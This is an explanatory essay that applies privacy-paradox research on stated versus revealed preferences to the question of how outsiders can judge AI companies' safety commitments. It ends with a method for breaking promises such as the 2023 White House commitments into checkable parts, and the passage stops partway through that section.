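# Stated and Revealed Commitment to Safety in Organizations That Build or Deploy AI

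## The privacy paradox and what it has to do with AI companies

Many companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) say that safety is a priority, and some say it comes first. Investors, regulators, customers and job applicants then have to judge how much that statement will matter when safety would delay a launch or lose the company a contract. Outsiders seldom see the meetings in which managers make such choices, so they must infer the company's commitment from what it says and the part of its conduct they can see.

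Privacy researchers have studied an inference of the same form for about 25 years. Many people who say in surveys that they care strongly about their privacy hand over personal data in shops and on websites for a small discount, or for nothing. This reported mismatch is called the privacy paradox. Scholars still disagree about what, if anything, it reveals about how much people value privacy. Their disagreement has produced experiments and warnings that also apply, with some adjustment, to companies.

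The comparison needs a small vocabulary. The examples are invented, except for the developer.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated commitment | What an organization says it will do for safety, or how much it says safety matters | A chief executive tells a newspaper that the company will never trade safety for speed |
| Revealed commitment | The priority for safety that an observer can infer from what an organization does when safety competes with something else it wants | A company holds back a finished model for six weeks to complete its security tests while a rival launches |
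| Developer | An organization that trains AI models | Anthropic, which trains the Claude models |
| Deployer | An organization that uses AI systems, usually made by others, in its own work or products | A hospital that buys a language model to draft discharge letters |
| Safety framework | A developer's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models | A policy that requires tests for help with biological weapons before each major release |
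| Pause commitment | A pledge to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards | A promise to withhold any model that can break into well-defended networks until its safeguards survive outside attack |

Revealed commitment is an inference, and two observers can draw it differently from the same conduct. Most of the trouble starts there.

### What people said and what they disclosed

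An early experiment comparing what people said about privacy with what they did took place at Humboldt University Berlin in December 2000. Earlier surveys had asked about privacy attitudes without observing behavior. For *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001) invited volunteers, nearly all of them students, to shop online for a compact camera or a winter jacket, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60 percent discount. Each participant first filled in a privacy questionnaire and signed a statement on how the data would be used. Some signed a mild version that cited their rights under European law, while others signed a harsh one under which the data would go to an anonymous entity for unknown purposes. An animated sales assistant, Luci, then invited them to leave a home address, without giving a reason, and offered 56 questions, each with a "no answer"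 button. Several questions, such as how photogenic the shopper was, had little to do with cameras or jackets.

The analysis covered 171 people. Based on their questionnaire answers, 30 percent counted as "privacy fundamentalists" and 24 percent as "marginally concerned"; the rest worried mainly about either being identified or being profiled. The fundamentalists answered 86 percent of Luci's questions, only ten percentage points less than the marginally concerned, and about a quarter of them volunteered a home address.

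Spiekermann and colleagues called the results alarming, but their address figures also support a less alarming conclusion. Among the marginally concerned, 70 percent gave an address under the mild statement and 59 percent under the harsh one, compared with 28 and 24 percent of the fundamentalists. The groups were small, around 50 people or fewer, but professed concern predicted fairly well who would withhold an address, even though it was a poor predictor of who would chat with Luci.

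In 2007, Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne compared intentions with behavior more directly. They asked people which data they would be willing to disclose, and twelve weeks later had market researchers request the same information. According to *The Perfect Storm* (Williams, Nurse and Creese, 2018), people disclosed far more of every type of data than they had said they would, including financial details. Norberg and her co-authors proposed that a sense of risk shapes what people intend to disclose, while trust in whoever is asking shapes what they do disclose, according to the summary in *Human Aspects and Perception of Privacy in Relation to Personalization* (Alekh, 2018). The legal scholar Daniel Solove credits the 2007 article with naming the phenomenon, although Susan Barnes had used the phrase "privacy paradox" in a title a year earlier.

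The Berlin questionnaire measured general concern about privacy, while Norberg and her co-authors measured whether people intended to disclose particular data and then whether they did. Company statements also vary in how specific they are. "We put safety first" resembles an answer to the Berlin questionnaire. A pause commitment is closer to a declared intention because it names an act and the conditions for it, so a company that breaks one can less easily dispute what it meant.

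Many more studies followed, some of which Solove (2021) collects in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*. In a German experiment, 95 percent of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, but nearly all of them then bought a DVD from the shop that charged one euro less and required their date of birth and monthly income. Williams and colleagues add that when both shops charged the same price, buyers split evenly between them, even though the more private shop was no longer more expensive. In another study, Gmail users rated the automated scanning of their email 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35 percent of respondents would pay anything to avoid it, and their median offer was $15 a year.

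Some findings are evidence against the privacy paradox. A survey by danah boyd and Eszter Hargittai found that most young adult Facebook users managed their privacy settings at least to some extent, and a review by Spyros Kokolakis cites more than ten studies from 2008 to 2014 that challenge the paradox. Critics have since questioned whether the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behavior is real.

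### The MIT digital currency experiment

A much larger test grew out of a student project. In the fall of 2014, the Bitcoin Club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) raised money from alumni to give each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates $100 in Bitcoin. The club wanted to start a digital currency community on campus, but the 3,108 students who signed up also had to make several decisions about their personal data. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) used random variations in the sign-up pages to study those decisions. The journal version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *MIS Quarterly* nine years later with Alex Moehring as a new co-author and keeps the main conclusions.

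Students first rated how important it was to them whether their peers, the government or the company behind their wallet (the software that stores and spends the currency) could trace their payments. They then chose among four wallets, shown in random order. Bank-like wallets such as Coinbase pool their users' transactions, which hides them from the public, but the company sees everything and the government may be able to as well. Electrum, an open-source wallet, works without an intermediary company and is harder for a government to track, but it records every payment on Bitcoin's public ledger under a pseudonym. Seventy-one percent of students chose a bank-like wallet and 9 percent chose Electrum.

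The 2017 working paper gives these effects:

| What changed | What students did | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of a pizza to share with friends | Gave only invalid email addresses for their friends | 5% | 2.5% |
| Bank-like wallet listed first | Chose a bank-like wallet | 65% | 78% |
| Electrum listed first | Chose Electrum | 8% | 12% |
| Extra text about encryption | Used a service that disguises payments on the public ledger | 2.3% | 1.2% |
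| Extra text about encryption | Kept phone number and address from the wallet company | 69% | 66% |
| Extra text about encryption | Did not link the wallet to a bank account | 88% | 85% |

People tend to retell the pizza result, but the effect is smaller than it sounds. All students were asked for the addresses of five friends. A random half were then also asked for three friends' addresses in exchange for a free pizza. Athey and colleagues compared the same students' answers to both requests, counting a student as protecting friends only if every address was invalid. The offer halved that share. But about 95 percent had given at least one genuine address without the offer of pizza, so the incentive changed the behavior of roughly three students in a hundred. The addresses were also already in MIT's online directory, so students mainly revealed who their friends were.

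The order of the wallets had a larger effect, and it matters more for interpreting companies' behavior. When none of the wallets that best protected a given kind of privacy was listed first, the share of students who chose one of them fell from 78 to 65 percent for privacy from the public, from 29 to 15 percent for privacy from the wallet company, and from 12 to 8 percent for privacy from the government. Students who had rated that kind of privacy as important responded to the order in the same way as other students, and they were no more likely to choose a wallet that best protected it.

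An option's position on a web page has nothing to do with what a person values, so if position can move a choice by 13 percentage points, a single choice is weak evidence of the chooser's values. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge people's values by what they do rather than what they say. The students' ratings, however, didn't predict which wallets they chose.

Half of the students also saw a table that compared the wallets' strengths and weaknesses. In the working paper's regressions, the table reduced the effect of list order from about 18 points to about 8 for two of the three kinds of privacy. It also made students less likely to pick a wallet that shut out the company. Athey and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version that more information about trade-offs does not stop people from going against their stated preferences.

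The encryption result is the weakest of the three. A random half of the students read a passage on how PGP encryption software keeps outsiders from reading messages. In this setting, PGP protected only the message in which a student reported a wallet address, not later payments. The researchers expected the passage to make students more careful, but all three measures moved the other way. Two of the changes are significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten, and the third is not significant. The working paper calls this evidence suggestive, and it is weak support for the claim that a company's reassuring safety page lulls its customers.

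### Two readings of the same gap

Solove sorts the responses to such findings into two camps. One makes what he calls the "behavior valuation argument," that people's behavior is a better measure of what they value than their words. Economists call this revealed preference, an idea that Paul Samuelson developed in 1938 to explain consumer choice without guessing what consumers are thinking. On this view, people who sell their data cheaply value it little. The law professor James Cooper, who supports this view, argues that surveys establish only that privacy, like most things, has some value, and that policymakers need to know what people will trade it for. He concludes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced privacy too aggressively.

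The "behavior distortion argument" holds that behavior is a poor guide to how much people value privacy because too many other things influence it. People favor immediate rewards over distant harms, accept default settings, misunderstand what they agree to, and use websites whose designers profit from disclosure. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found that people would pay about $5 a month to keep their data private but wanted $80 a month to give that privacy up. If the price people put on privacy varies sixteenfold with how the question is asked, no single transaction can show how much they value it. Proponents of this argument, often the same researchers who ran the experiments, usually want regulation that reduces the distortions.

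The MIT data support either view, as Athey and colleagues acknowledge. Solove rejects both and argues that general attitudes and specific decisions about risk were never in conflict. Cofone, in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, attributes the behavior to uncertainty about future harm.

Both readings also appear in arguments about AI companies. Suppose a developer has declared that safety comes first, but when a rival announces a launch date, the developer cuts the testing of its own new model from eight weeks to two. One observer concludes from the cut that the company puts competing with its rival ahead of safety. Another replies that the company had no real choice, because customers and investors would otherwise have gone to the rival, which may test even less, and a developer without customers can't make anyone safer.

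The first observer concludes too much from a single launch, since the missing six weeks may have held little of value for safety. But the second observer's defense is weaker for a company than it would be for a student at MIT. The student who took the first wallet on the list gained almost nothing by it and would probably not cite its position as a reason. An executive who fears losing customers is weighing a real loss. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a company's priorities when it gives way to competition, provided they know roughly how much it stood to lose. They learn much less from a company that cuts its tests to escape bankruptcy than from one that cuts them to win a week of headlines.

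A company can also say after any decision that it had "no real choice", so the claim needs evidence, such as other developers doing the same under the same pressure, or the company first giving up other things to save its testing time. This evidence will always be rougher than the MIT team's, because nobody can randomly assign rivals to developers the way pages were randomly assigned to students.

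The two readings also have different political implications when applied to companies rather than consumers. For consumers, the valuation argument usually supports the case for less regulation, on the grounds that the law need not protect privacy if nobody cares much about it. For AI developers, the same argument supports outside control, because a company that places little value on safety will not provide it voluntarily. The claim that competition leaves companies no choice supports rules that bind all competitors at once, so a company that makes this claim but opposes such rules should explain why.

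### Where a firm is unlike a consumer

A participant in Berlin who ticked "very concerned" gained nothing by it, except perhaps a flattering self-image. A company, by contrast, can use its statements to reassure investors, persuade a regulator that new rules are unnecessary, and recruit engineers who would not join a reckless employer. An outsider should therefore expect companies to favor what their audience wants to hear. But companies address several audiences, so a reader can compare what one tells its investors with what it tells a parliamentary committee. A company that misleads its investors can also face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to be accurate that survey respondents don't have.

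A company also differs from a consumer in that different people may make its commitments and its decisions. The same student rated privacy and picked the wallet, so a mismatch between the two at least raises a question about that student's thinking. In a company, a policy team may write the safety framework, a product manager may set the launch date, and the board may approve the budget. If the launch date conflicts with the framework, the policy team may have lost an argument or never been consulted. Calling this hypocrisy assumes that one person held both positions. For an outsider, the practical question is who has the authority to stop a launch, because a safety team's sincere belief in its own framework matters little if someone else has that authority.

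AI developers and people who share their personal data also differ in what they know. Solove and Cofone both stress that people cannot know what will become of their data, which makes careless disclosure easier to forgive. Developers are often uncertain about the risks of their models too, but they have less of an excuse because they know more than anyone outside. They run the tests and choose which results to publish.

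The difference that most changes the inference is that firms help create the options they later choose among. The MIT students chose among four wallets in an order someone else had set. A developer sets its own launch dates, signs its own funding agreements, decides how many testers to hire, and can lobby for or against rules that would also slow its rivals. A company may have no good option in December because of what it promised investors in March. The March decision is then better evidence of its commitment to safety, and an observer who looks only at December will overestimate either its guilt or its helplessness. No developer controls how fast the others move, however, and deployers usually control even less. A hospital that must choose between two vendors' systems, on contracts the vendors wrote, is in a position much closer to the students', and privacy researchers' explanations of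 consumer behavior fit it better than they fit the company that trained the model.

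## Testing whether a gap between words and conduct is real

Before asking why a company fell short of its words, an observer should check whether it did. Critics of the privacy paradox have found several ways in which people's words and conduct can seem to conflict when they don't. The words and the conduct may have concerned different things, or researchers may have measured one of them badly. The act may also have been harder than the statement, or the choice may have shown little about what the person valued. Each criticism can be used to test an accusation against a company, and a company will find it much harder to answer an accusation that passes every test.

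### Correspondence

In the early 1930s, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, but of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same establishments asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. LaPiere published the results in 1934, and many psychologists later cited them as evidence that attitudes do not guide behavior.

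But the letter and the visit differed in several ways. The letter asked about a category of people, while the clerk at the desk saw two particular guests with a white professor. The two were also six months apart, and the person who answered the letter may never have worked at the desk.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, proposed that an attitude and an act correspond if they share the same action, target (the object of the action), context and time. They reviewed the existing research and found strong relations between attitudes and behavior only where at least the action and the target matched closely.

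Even when the questionnaire is good, poor correspondence between the attitude and the behavior measured can hide a relation between them. Armitage and Christian cite a 1937 study in which Stephen Corey used an established, reliable scale to measure students' attitudes to cheating, then checked who cheated. The correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their example of the remedy is to predict whether people will work out in a gym next week by asking what they think of working out in a gym next week. General attitudes predict single acts poorly, but they predict conduct across many situations somewhat better, because the peculiarities of each occasion partly cancel out.

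In this invented case, a developer that has made both a general statement and a specific promise is late with a safety report:

| | General statement | Specific promise | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or conduct | "We take safety seriously" | "We will publish a safety report on every new model at release" | Released a model in March and its safety report in April |
| Action | None named | Publish | Published |
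| Target | Safety in general | A report on the new model | A report on the new model |
| Context | None named | Every release | A release to all customers |
| Time | None named | Release day | Four weeks after release |

The late report doesn't disprove the company's general statement that it takes safety seriously, because that statement set no deadline and the company may act on it in many other ways. Testing it requires a record of many decisions over several years. The company broke its specific promise when release day came without the report. If only a few selected customers had received a preview, the company could still argue that this wasn't a release, so a careful promise also defines what counts as one.

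Correspondence limits what companies can claim from the evidence, as well as what their critics can. A single report, whether late or on time, can't show whether a developer is careful about safety in general.

### Measurement

LaPiere may have been less interested in hypocrisy than the psychologists who cited his study were. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that he understood a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way and doubted that a questionnaire could measure it. On this reading, his study showed a mismatch between people's attitudes and a poor measure of those attitudes.

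Privacy questionnaires have a similar weakness. Colnago, Cranor and colleagues (*Is it a concern or a preference?*, 2022) asked Americans what each of 69 survey statements expressed, including 30 from widely used privacy scales. People can want their messages to stay private (a preference) without worrying that anyone will read them (a concern), and they can worry about it while assuming it will happen (an expectation). Participants often took statements meant to measure concern as expressions of preference, and none of the 69 statements measured only one thing. If researchers record a preference as a concern and then find that the person takes no precautions, the apparent contradiction may come from the mislabeling.

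The wording of a question can also distort the answer. According to *Measuring Privacy*, what people disclose depends on the situation, so a survey question that doesn't specify the situation is highly ambiguous. Braunstein, Granka and Staddon (2011), in *Indirect Content Privacy Surveys*, suspect that asking about privacy itself provokes an emotional reaction, which may partly explain why people report so much concern.

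Observers of AI companies can also mistake other kinds of statements for commitments. "We are deeply worried about misuse" is an expression of concern, "we would welcome outside testing of all advanced models" is a preference that the company may never have to act on, and "we expect to finish our security review by June" is a forecast. None of these is a promise, so an observer who counts them as commitments will overstate how often companies break their word.

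Even a well-labeled measure contains random error, and random error makes relations look weaker than they are. Psychologists describe the amount of error by a measure's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences and not from chance. The effect on a correlation follows the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

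Suppose the true correlation between companies' stated and revealed commitment to safety is 0.5. An analyst scores the statements of 40 companies with a reliability of 0.7, and scores their conduct from scattered press coverage with a reliability of only 0.4. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is about 0.53. The analyst will therefore observe a correlation of about 0.26, and statements will seem to account for 7 percent of the differences in conduct instead of 25 percent. Even if words and conduct were perfectly correlated, these measures would give a correlation of only 0.53.

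The analyst can measure conduct more reliably by collecting more evidence of it. If four indicators each have a reliability of 0.4 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of about 0.73, and the observed correlation rises from 0.26 to about 0.36. Four newspaper articles based on the same press release would add almost nothing, because they would share their errors.

Even established questionnaires can be unreliable. Researchers had long used one of the most popular privacy scales to study the privacy paradox, but nobody had done a dedicated check of it, so Groß (2021) tested it on 1,031 people in *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns*. The scale's reliability has not always met the usual standards.

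The attenuation formula describes a correlation across many companies, so a single company cannot cite it to excuse a broken promise. The formula also assumes that errors are random. If every company exaggerates its safety work by a similar amount, every score will be too high, but the correlation may be unaffected.

### Difficulty

LaPiere's hotels also illustrate an argument that the psychologist Donald Campbell made in 1963. Refusing Chinese guests by letter is easier than refusing them at the desk, where they are standing with a professor and a refusal risks an unpleasant scene. A mildly prejudiced hotelkeeper would therefore refuse by letter but accept them in person, and this would not be inconsistent. A hotelkeeper who promised rooms by letter and then turned the guests away at the desk would be inconsistent, but LaPiere's figures contain no sign of such people.

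Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, develop this into a method for measuring attitudes. They rank acts by difficulty, which can come from expense, effort or social disapproval. An environmentalist might do the following, from easiest to hardest: acknowledge that humans cause climate change, vote for green candidates, recycle cardboard regularly and give up meat. In the strictest version of the method, anyone who performs a difficult act also performs all the easier ones, so the hardest act a person is willing to perform indicates the strength of the attitude.

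Because real people are less orderly, Kaiser and Wilson prefer the Rasch model, which gives only a probability. With *a* for the strength of the attitude and *d* for the difficulty of the act, on the same scale, the formula is:

probability of the act = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

When the attitude is as strong as the act is difficult, the probability of acting is 50 percent. Suppose a company has a moderate commitment to safety of 1. Publishing a statement of principles has a difficulty of −2, and postponing a major launch has a difficulty of 3. The company will publish the statement with a probability of 95 percent and postpone the launch with a probability of 12 percent. The same moderate commitment therefore explains both publishing the principles and launching on schedule.

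Whether this clears the company of hypocrisy depends on what its statement claimed. A company that said "safety matters to us" and then refused to postpone a launch has shown that safety matters to it up to a point. But a company that said it would never put speed ahead of safety promised to wait even when waiting is hard. It can't use that difficulty as a defense if it knowingly launches a model before completing the safety tests it considers necessary.

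Applying the method to companies takes some care because it assumes that acts have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone in a given society. A three-month delay that barely affects a rich technology group could ruin a start-up with four months of cash, so observers should compare companies of similar means or adjust for the difference. They should also avoid circular reasoning, such as inferring weak commitment from a rushed launch and then explaining the launch by weak commitment. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this by measuring the attitude with one set of acts and using it to predict others. An observer could likewise estimate a company's commitment from its past decisions and use that estimate to predict the next one.

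Psychologists still disagree about how difficulty changes the link between attitudes and behavior. Measured attitudes often predict single acts poorly, and Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, suggest that part of this attitude-behavior gap may come from ignoring how difficult the acts are. But Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, describe three rival models: as acts get harder, attitudes might matter more, matter less, or change direction in how much they matter, rising over part of the scale and falling over the rest. One version of the third model has a simple statistical basis, which is that acts are more informative when some companies perform them and others don't. If every company publishes a statement of principles and none ever cancels a product, neither act can distinguish the committed companies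 from the rest.

### What a choice reveals

Economists who infer preferences from choices rely on conditions that many real choices do not meet. The chooser must know the options and roughly what would follow from each, and must be free to take any of them. The choice must also involve giving up money or something else the chooser wants, because otherwise it shows very little about how much the chooser values the option taken.

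If these conditions hold, a choice sets a minimum or maximum on how much an organization values a safety improvement. Suppose a developer can make a model somewhat safer by postponing its launch, but would lose $30 million in revenue by doing so. If it postpones, it values the added safety at $30 million or more. If it would refuse to pay $80 million for the same improvement, it values it at less than $80 million. The refusal does not show that the developer places no value on the improvement, although critics of companies often write as though it did.

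If a safety measure has other benefits, their value must be subtracted from its cost to estimate how much the company values safety. If a postponement costs a company $30 million but also brings $10 million worth of good publicity, the company has shown only that it values safety at $20 million or more. A safety measure that the law requires reveals even less, since the company had little choice.

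A company's choices also depend on its beliefs about risk. Suppose a company refuses a $40 million audit because its engineers think the audit would lower the chance of a serious accident by one tenth of a percentage point. Its refusal implies that it values avoiding the accident at less than $40 billion, which is compatible with caring about it a great deal. If the engineers expected a reduction of two percentage points, the refusal would imply a value below $2 billion. An outsider who doesn't know what the engineers believed cannot tell these cases apart, so internal estimates of risk are more useful to an investigator than the refusal alone.

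A company's refusal of a cheap safety measure is especially revealing. In the German DVD experiment, buyers who chose the cheaper shop showed only that they valued the extra privacy at less than one euro. When prices were equal, buyers split evenly between the shops, which is harder to reconcile with concern about privacy because the protection was free. Half the buyers either did not care about it or did not notice the difference. A company that declines a free and effective safeguard can seldom claim it didn't notice, especially if its own staff proposed the measure.

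The economist Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, questioned whether choices alone can reveal preferences. He used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If both players follow a rule against betrayal, both benefit, but neither is choosing what their own preferences recommend. An observer who sees only their choices, and not the rule, could misread their preferences. Similarly, two AI developers racing each other may both prefer that neither race. Because neither can bring about a joint slowdown alone, their conduct looks the same as that of developers that prefer racing to a joint slowdown.

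*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances in which choices are likely to misrepresent what people want: they choose passively, the options are complex, they have little experience with them, someone is marketing the options to them, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. The effect of list order on the MIT students' choice of wallet fits this account. A small clinic that leaves a vendor's default settings in place on its first AI system may face all five. A developer that shortens its own safety tests chooses actively and knows the product, so its choice is much better evidence of what it wants, although it may still be tempted to take revenue now and bear the risks later.

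Solove's distinction between general attitudes and specific decisions about risk also applies to companies. If a company pays $30 million for a safety measure, it values that measure at $30 million at least, but the payment is little evidence of how much it values the next one. However, companies face such decisions repeatedly and employ people to prepare them, so a series of choices at known prices gives a better estimate of a company's priorities than most consumers' choices give of theirs.

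### What is left of the privacy paradox

The strong version of the privacy paradox holds that people's concern about privacy is unrelated to how much they disclose. In 2017, Baruh and colleagues pooled 37 studies and found a correlation of −0.13 between concern and information sharing, so more worried people shared slightly less. *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, by Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, calculates that a study needs 762 participants to detect an effect this small 95 percent of the time. The median study in the pool had 300, and a study that size would miss the effect almost four times in ten. Some of the early evidence for the paradox may therefore come from studies too small to detect the effect.

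A second meta-analysis, by Yu and colleagues (2020), found no significant direct effect of privacy concern on disclosure and concluded that the privacy paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun dispute this in *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (2021). A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that an effect is absent. Yu and colleagues also left out the part of the effect that passes through people's intentions. This is like concluding that a safety team has no influence because its views predict nothing more once the launch date it negotiated is taken into account. Some of their statistics were impossible. They rejected a model that included the direct effect because it fitted the data badly, with an error index of 0.368, but a model of that type fits perfectly by construction.

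These objections are sound, but the 2020 data still don't show a strong relation. The overall correlation was −0.063, which corresponds to less than half a percent of the variance in disclosure. If −0.05 is the smallest effect worth caring about, as Dienlin and Sun propose for illustration, every value in the plausible range from the 2017 analysis (−0.18 to −0.07) is large enough to matter. The range from the 2020 analysis (−0.12 to −0.005) includes both meaningful and negligible effects.

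Both meta-analyses mostly compare different people with one another. To study whether a person who becomes more worried also becomes more careful, Dienlin, Masur and Trepte surveyed the same 1,403 Germans three times, six months apart, beginning in May 2014. They asked respondents how worried they were about institutions and strangers obtaining their information, how often they disclosed ten kinds of personal information online, and how sensible they thought it was to disclose each kind.

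| Relation | Between different people | Within the same person | Effect six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern and sharing | −0.09 | −0.10 | None detected |
| Favorable attitude to sharing and actual sharing | 0.66 | 0.15 | None detected |

People who worried more than others shared slightly less, and people also shared slightly less than usual when they worried more than usual. Measurement error explains little of why these relations are weak. The scales had reliabilities above 0.9, so correcting for attenuation would change a correlation of −0.09 only to about −0.10. How closely the questions matched explains much more. When the attitude questions matched the sharing questions item by item, the correlation between people reached 0.66.

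That figure probably overstates the link between attitudes and conduct. The participants reported their own behavior, and people who have just called it unwise to disclose a home address may be reluctant to admit that they do it every week. The correlation within persons is also much lower, at 0.15. Dienlin and colleagues treat their results as further evidence against the privacy paradox. The results are good evidence against the claim that concern and conduct are unrelated, but a German's level of concern about privacy, taken alone, would still have predicted that person's disclosures very badly.

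Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, tested correspondence differently in a later American survey. They surveyed 1,398 social media users in early 2023 and separated privacy from other people from privacy from companies and governments. Users who worried about other people did more to protect themselves from other people, such as limiting who could see their posts, with a standardized effect of 0.22. The matching effect for companies and governments was 0.24. These effects are modest but larger than those for general concern and disclosure, perhaps partly because protecting oneself is a different kind of act from withholding information.

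Wang and colleagues had also expected the link to be weaker among people who saw benefits in sharing data or had become cynical about protecting it. Either effect could plausibly have explained a gap, but the survey supported neither. The link was slightly stronger among cynical users, and stronger among those who saw benefits in sharing data with companies. The survey relied on self-reports collected at one point in time, so it cannot show that worry causes caution. Tobias Dienlin co-wrote this paper, the German panel study and the reply to Yu and colleagues, so the three are less independent than they may appear.

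Some gaps remain even when the words and the conduct concern the same specific thing, as they did in the 2007 study by Norberg and her co-authors. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, cite other cases, including a study in which people's specific attitudes to app privacy did not predict which apps they downloaded. They find it implausible that attitudes always predict behavior, and equally implausible that they never do. The evidence fits this position better than the claim that the privacy paradox is a myth or the claim that people's words are worthless.

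The German study's distinction between differences among people and changes within one person is also useful for studying companies. Some developers may both promise and do more safety work than others because their founders cared about safety from the beginning. Their promises would then be a sign of commitment, but a new promise would not necessarily change their conduct. To find out whether it does, an observer can compare a company's conduct before and after the promise, and check whether rivals that promised nothing changed over the same period.

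### Saying less and doing more

People can also do more to protect themselves than their stated views suggest. Colnago and her co-authors asked 60 Americans how they protected their privacy and compiled a list of 77 behaviors, such as lowering one's voice during a sensitive conversation or turning off location tracking. They then asked 255 other people about ten of these behaviors. On average, the respondents had done 7.7 of the ten at least once. Three days later, 73 of them answered questions about their views on privacy, and 52 of the 73 (71 percent) expressed at least one dismissive view but had taken at least one protective step.

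The threshold for that figure was very low. Almost everyone did something protective, so one dismissive answer to any of dozens of statements was usually enough to count as a mismatch. When the researchers told people with dismissive general views that they were perhaps not particularly concerned about privacy, more than two thirds disagreed. Counting only those who accepted the description, 27 percent of the 73 still showed a mismatch. Colnago and colleagues call their work exploratory, and the sample is too small for a precise estimate of how common the reverse gap is.

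The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. Most often, they said that protecting themselves had made them less worried. Others had acted for reasons they did not consider privacy, such as avoiding spam or wanting time alone. One participant avoided government surveillance without worrying about it, and called this "a stand based on my values, not my concerns." A survey that measured only worry would have misclassified this person as indifferent.

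A company that says little about AI safety may still take it seriously. A bank may publish nothing on the subject but test each AI system for months before using it, because it has tested its credit models that way for years and treats the work as risk control. Its managers may sound relaxed about AI because they trust those tests. Its lawyers may also advise against public promises, since customers or regulators could later hold the bank to them. A ranking of companies by the number and warmth of their safety pledges would put this bank near the bottom, below a competitor that has a well-written charter but employs no one to test its systems.

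The same tests apply to the bank's conduct as to anyone else's. If regulators require every check the bank performs, the checks show that it obeys the law, but not what it would do without the requirement. If the bank tests only for financial losses, its testing does not correspond to a claim about protecting customers from harm. A company's claim that it does far more for safety than it can disclose is a statement like any other, and an observer should believe it only to the extent that someone outside the company can examine the work.

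## Turning a company's safety statements into claims that can be checked

Companies seldom write their safety statements for readers who intend to check them. A single web page may mix promises with forecasts and descriptions of current practice, and the company can change it at any time. Before comparing the page with the company's conduct, an observer has to pick out the promises, record their wording and date, and decide what would count as keeping each one.

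### Splitting a promise into fields

The first step is to collect every version of the statement, because a small edit can change what a promise covers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such edit. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments that applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. When eight more companies signed in September, the text referred instead to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that trailed its rivals could keep releasing models that the commitments did not cover.

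The observer then splits each promise into six fields. These cover the action, target, context and time that Ajzen and Fishbein's rule of correspondence requires, as well as who must act, what would prove the promise was kept, and how much leeway the wording allows. The table splits up two promises from July 2023 about red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. One is from the White House text that all the companies signed, and the other is from Microsoft's (2023) statement of its own plans.

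| Field | White House text | Microsoft's text |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each company that signed | Microsoft |
| Action | Develop a red-teaming program that draws on independent experts | Organize red-team testing by one or more experts from outside Microsoft |
| Trigger | A major public release of a new model "within scope" | A new and highly capable foundation model that Microsoft trains itself |
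| Deadline | Implied: before release | Before release |
| Evidence that would settle it | A description of the program and of the experts' part in it | A dated test report that identifies the outside testers |
| Words of discretion | "Major" | "Highly capable" |

Microsoft's version is easier to check because it specifies an act and when it must happen. However, a single outside expert would satisfy it, and it covers only models that Microsoft trains. For the OpenAI models it sold through its Azure cloud service, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to whatever red-teaming results OpenAI published.

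Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence of external red-teaming in Microsoft's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a zero. Microsoft may have broken its promise, or it may have commissioned the tests and published nothing about them. The promise may also not have applied yet. The language models Microsoft had released under its own name by then were mostly small, and it could have argued that none of them was "highly capable." An observer who has filled in the trigger field will notice this possibility before accusing the company.

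An observer should judge each promise as kept, broken, not yet due or unknown. The criteria for each verdict should be written down before the observer examines the company's conduct, because it is easy to call a promise vague after a favorite company has failed to keep it. Any field the company's statement doesn't answer should stay empty. If the company gave no deadline, for example, the observer can criticize the omission but can't invent a date and then declare the company late. Two people should fill in the fields separately and compare their answers, because disagreement usually points to wording that the company could also exploit.

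### The White House commitments

The fullest test of AI companies' promises to a government covers 16 companies. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments, but nobody was required to monitor whether they complied. The commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI for problems such as climate change.

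Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words. The seventh commitment shows why this was necessary. Its key sentence begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and goes on through several other worthy aims. The researchers made four indicators of it:

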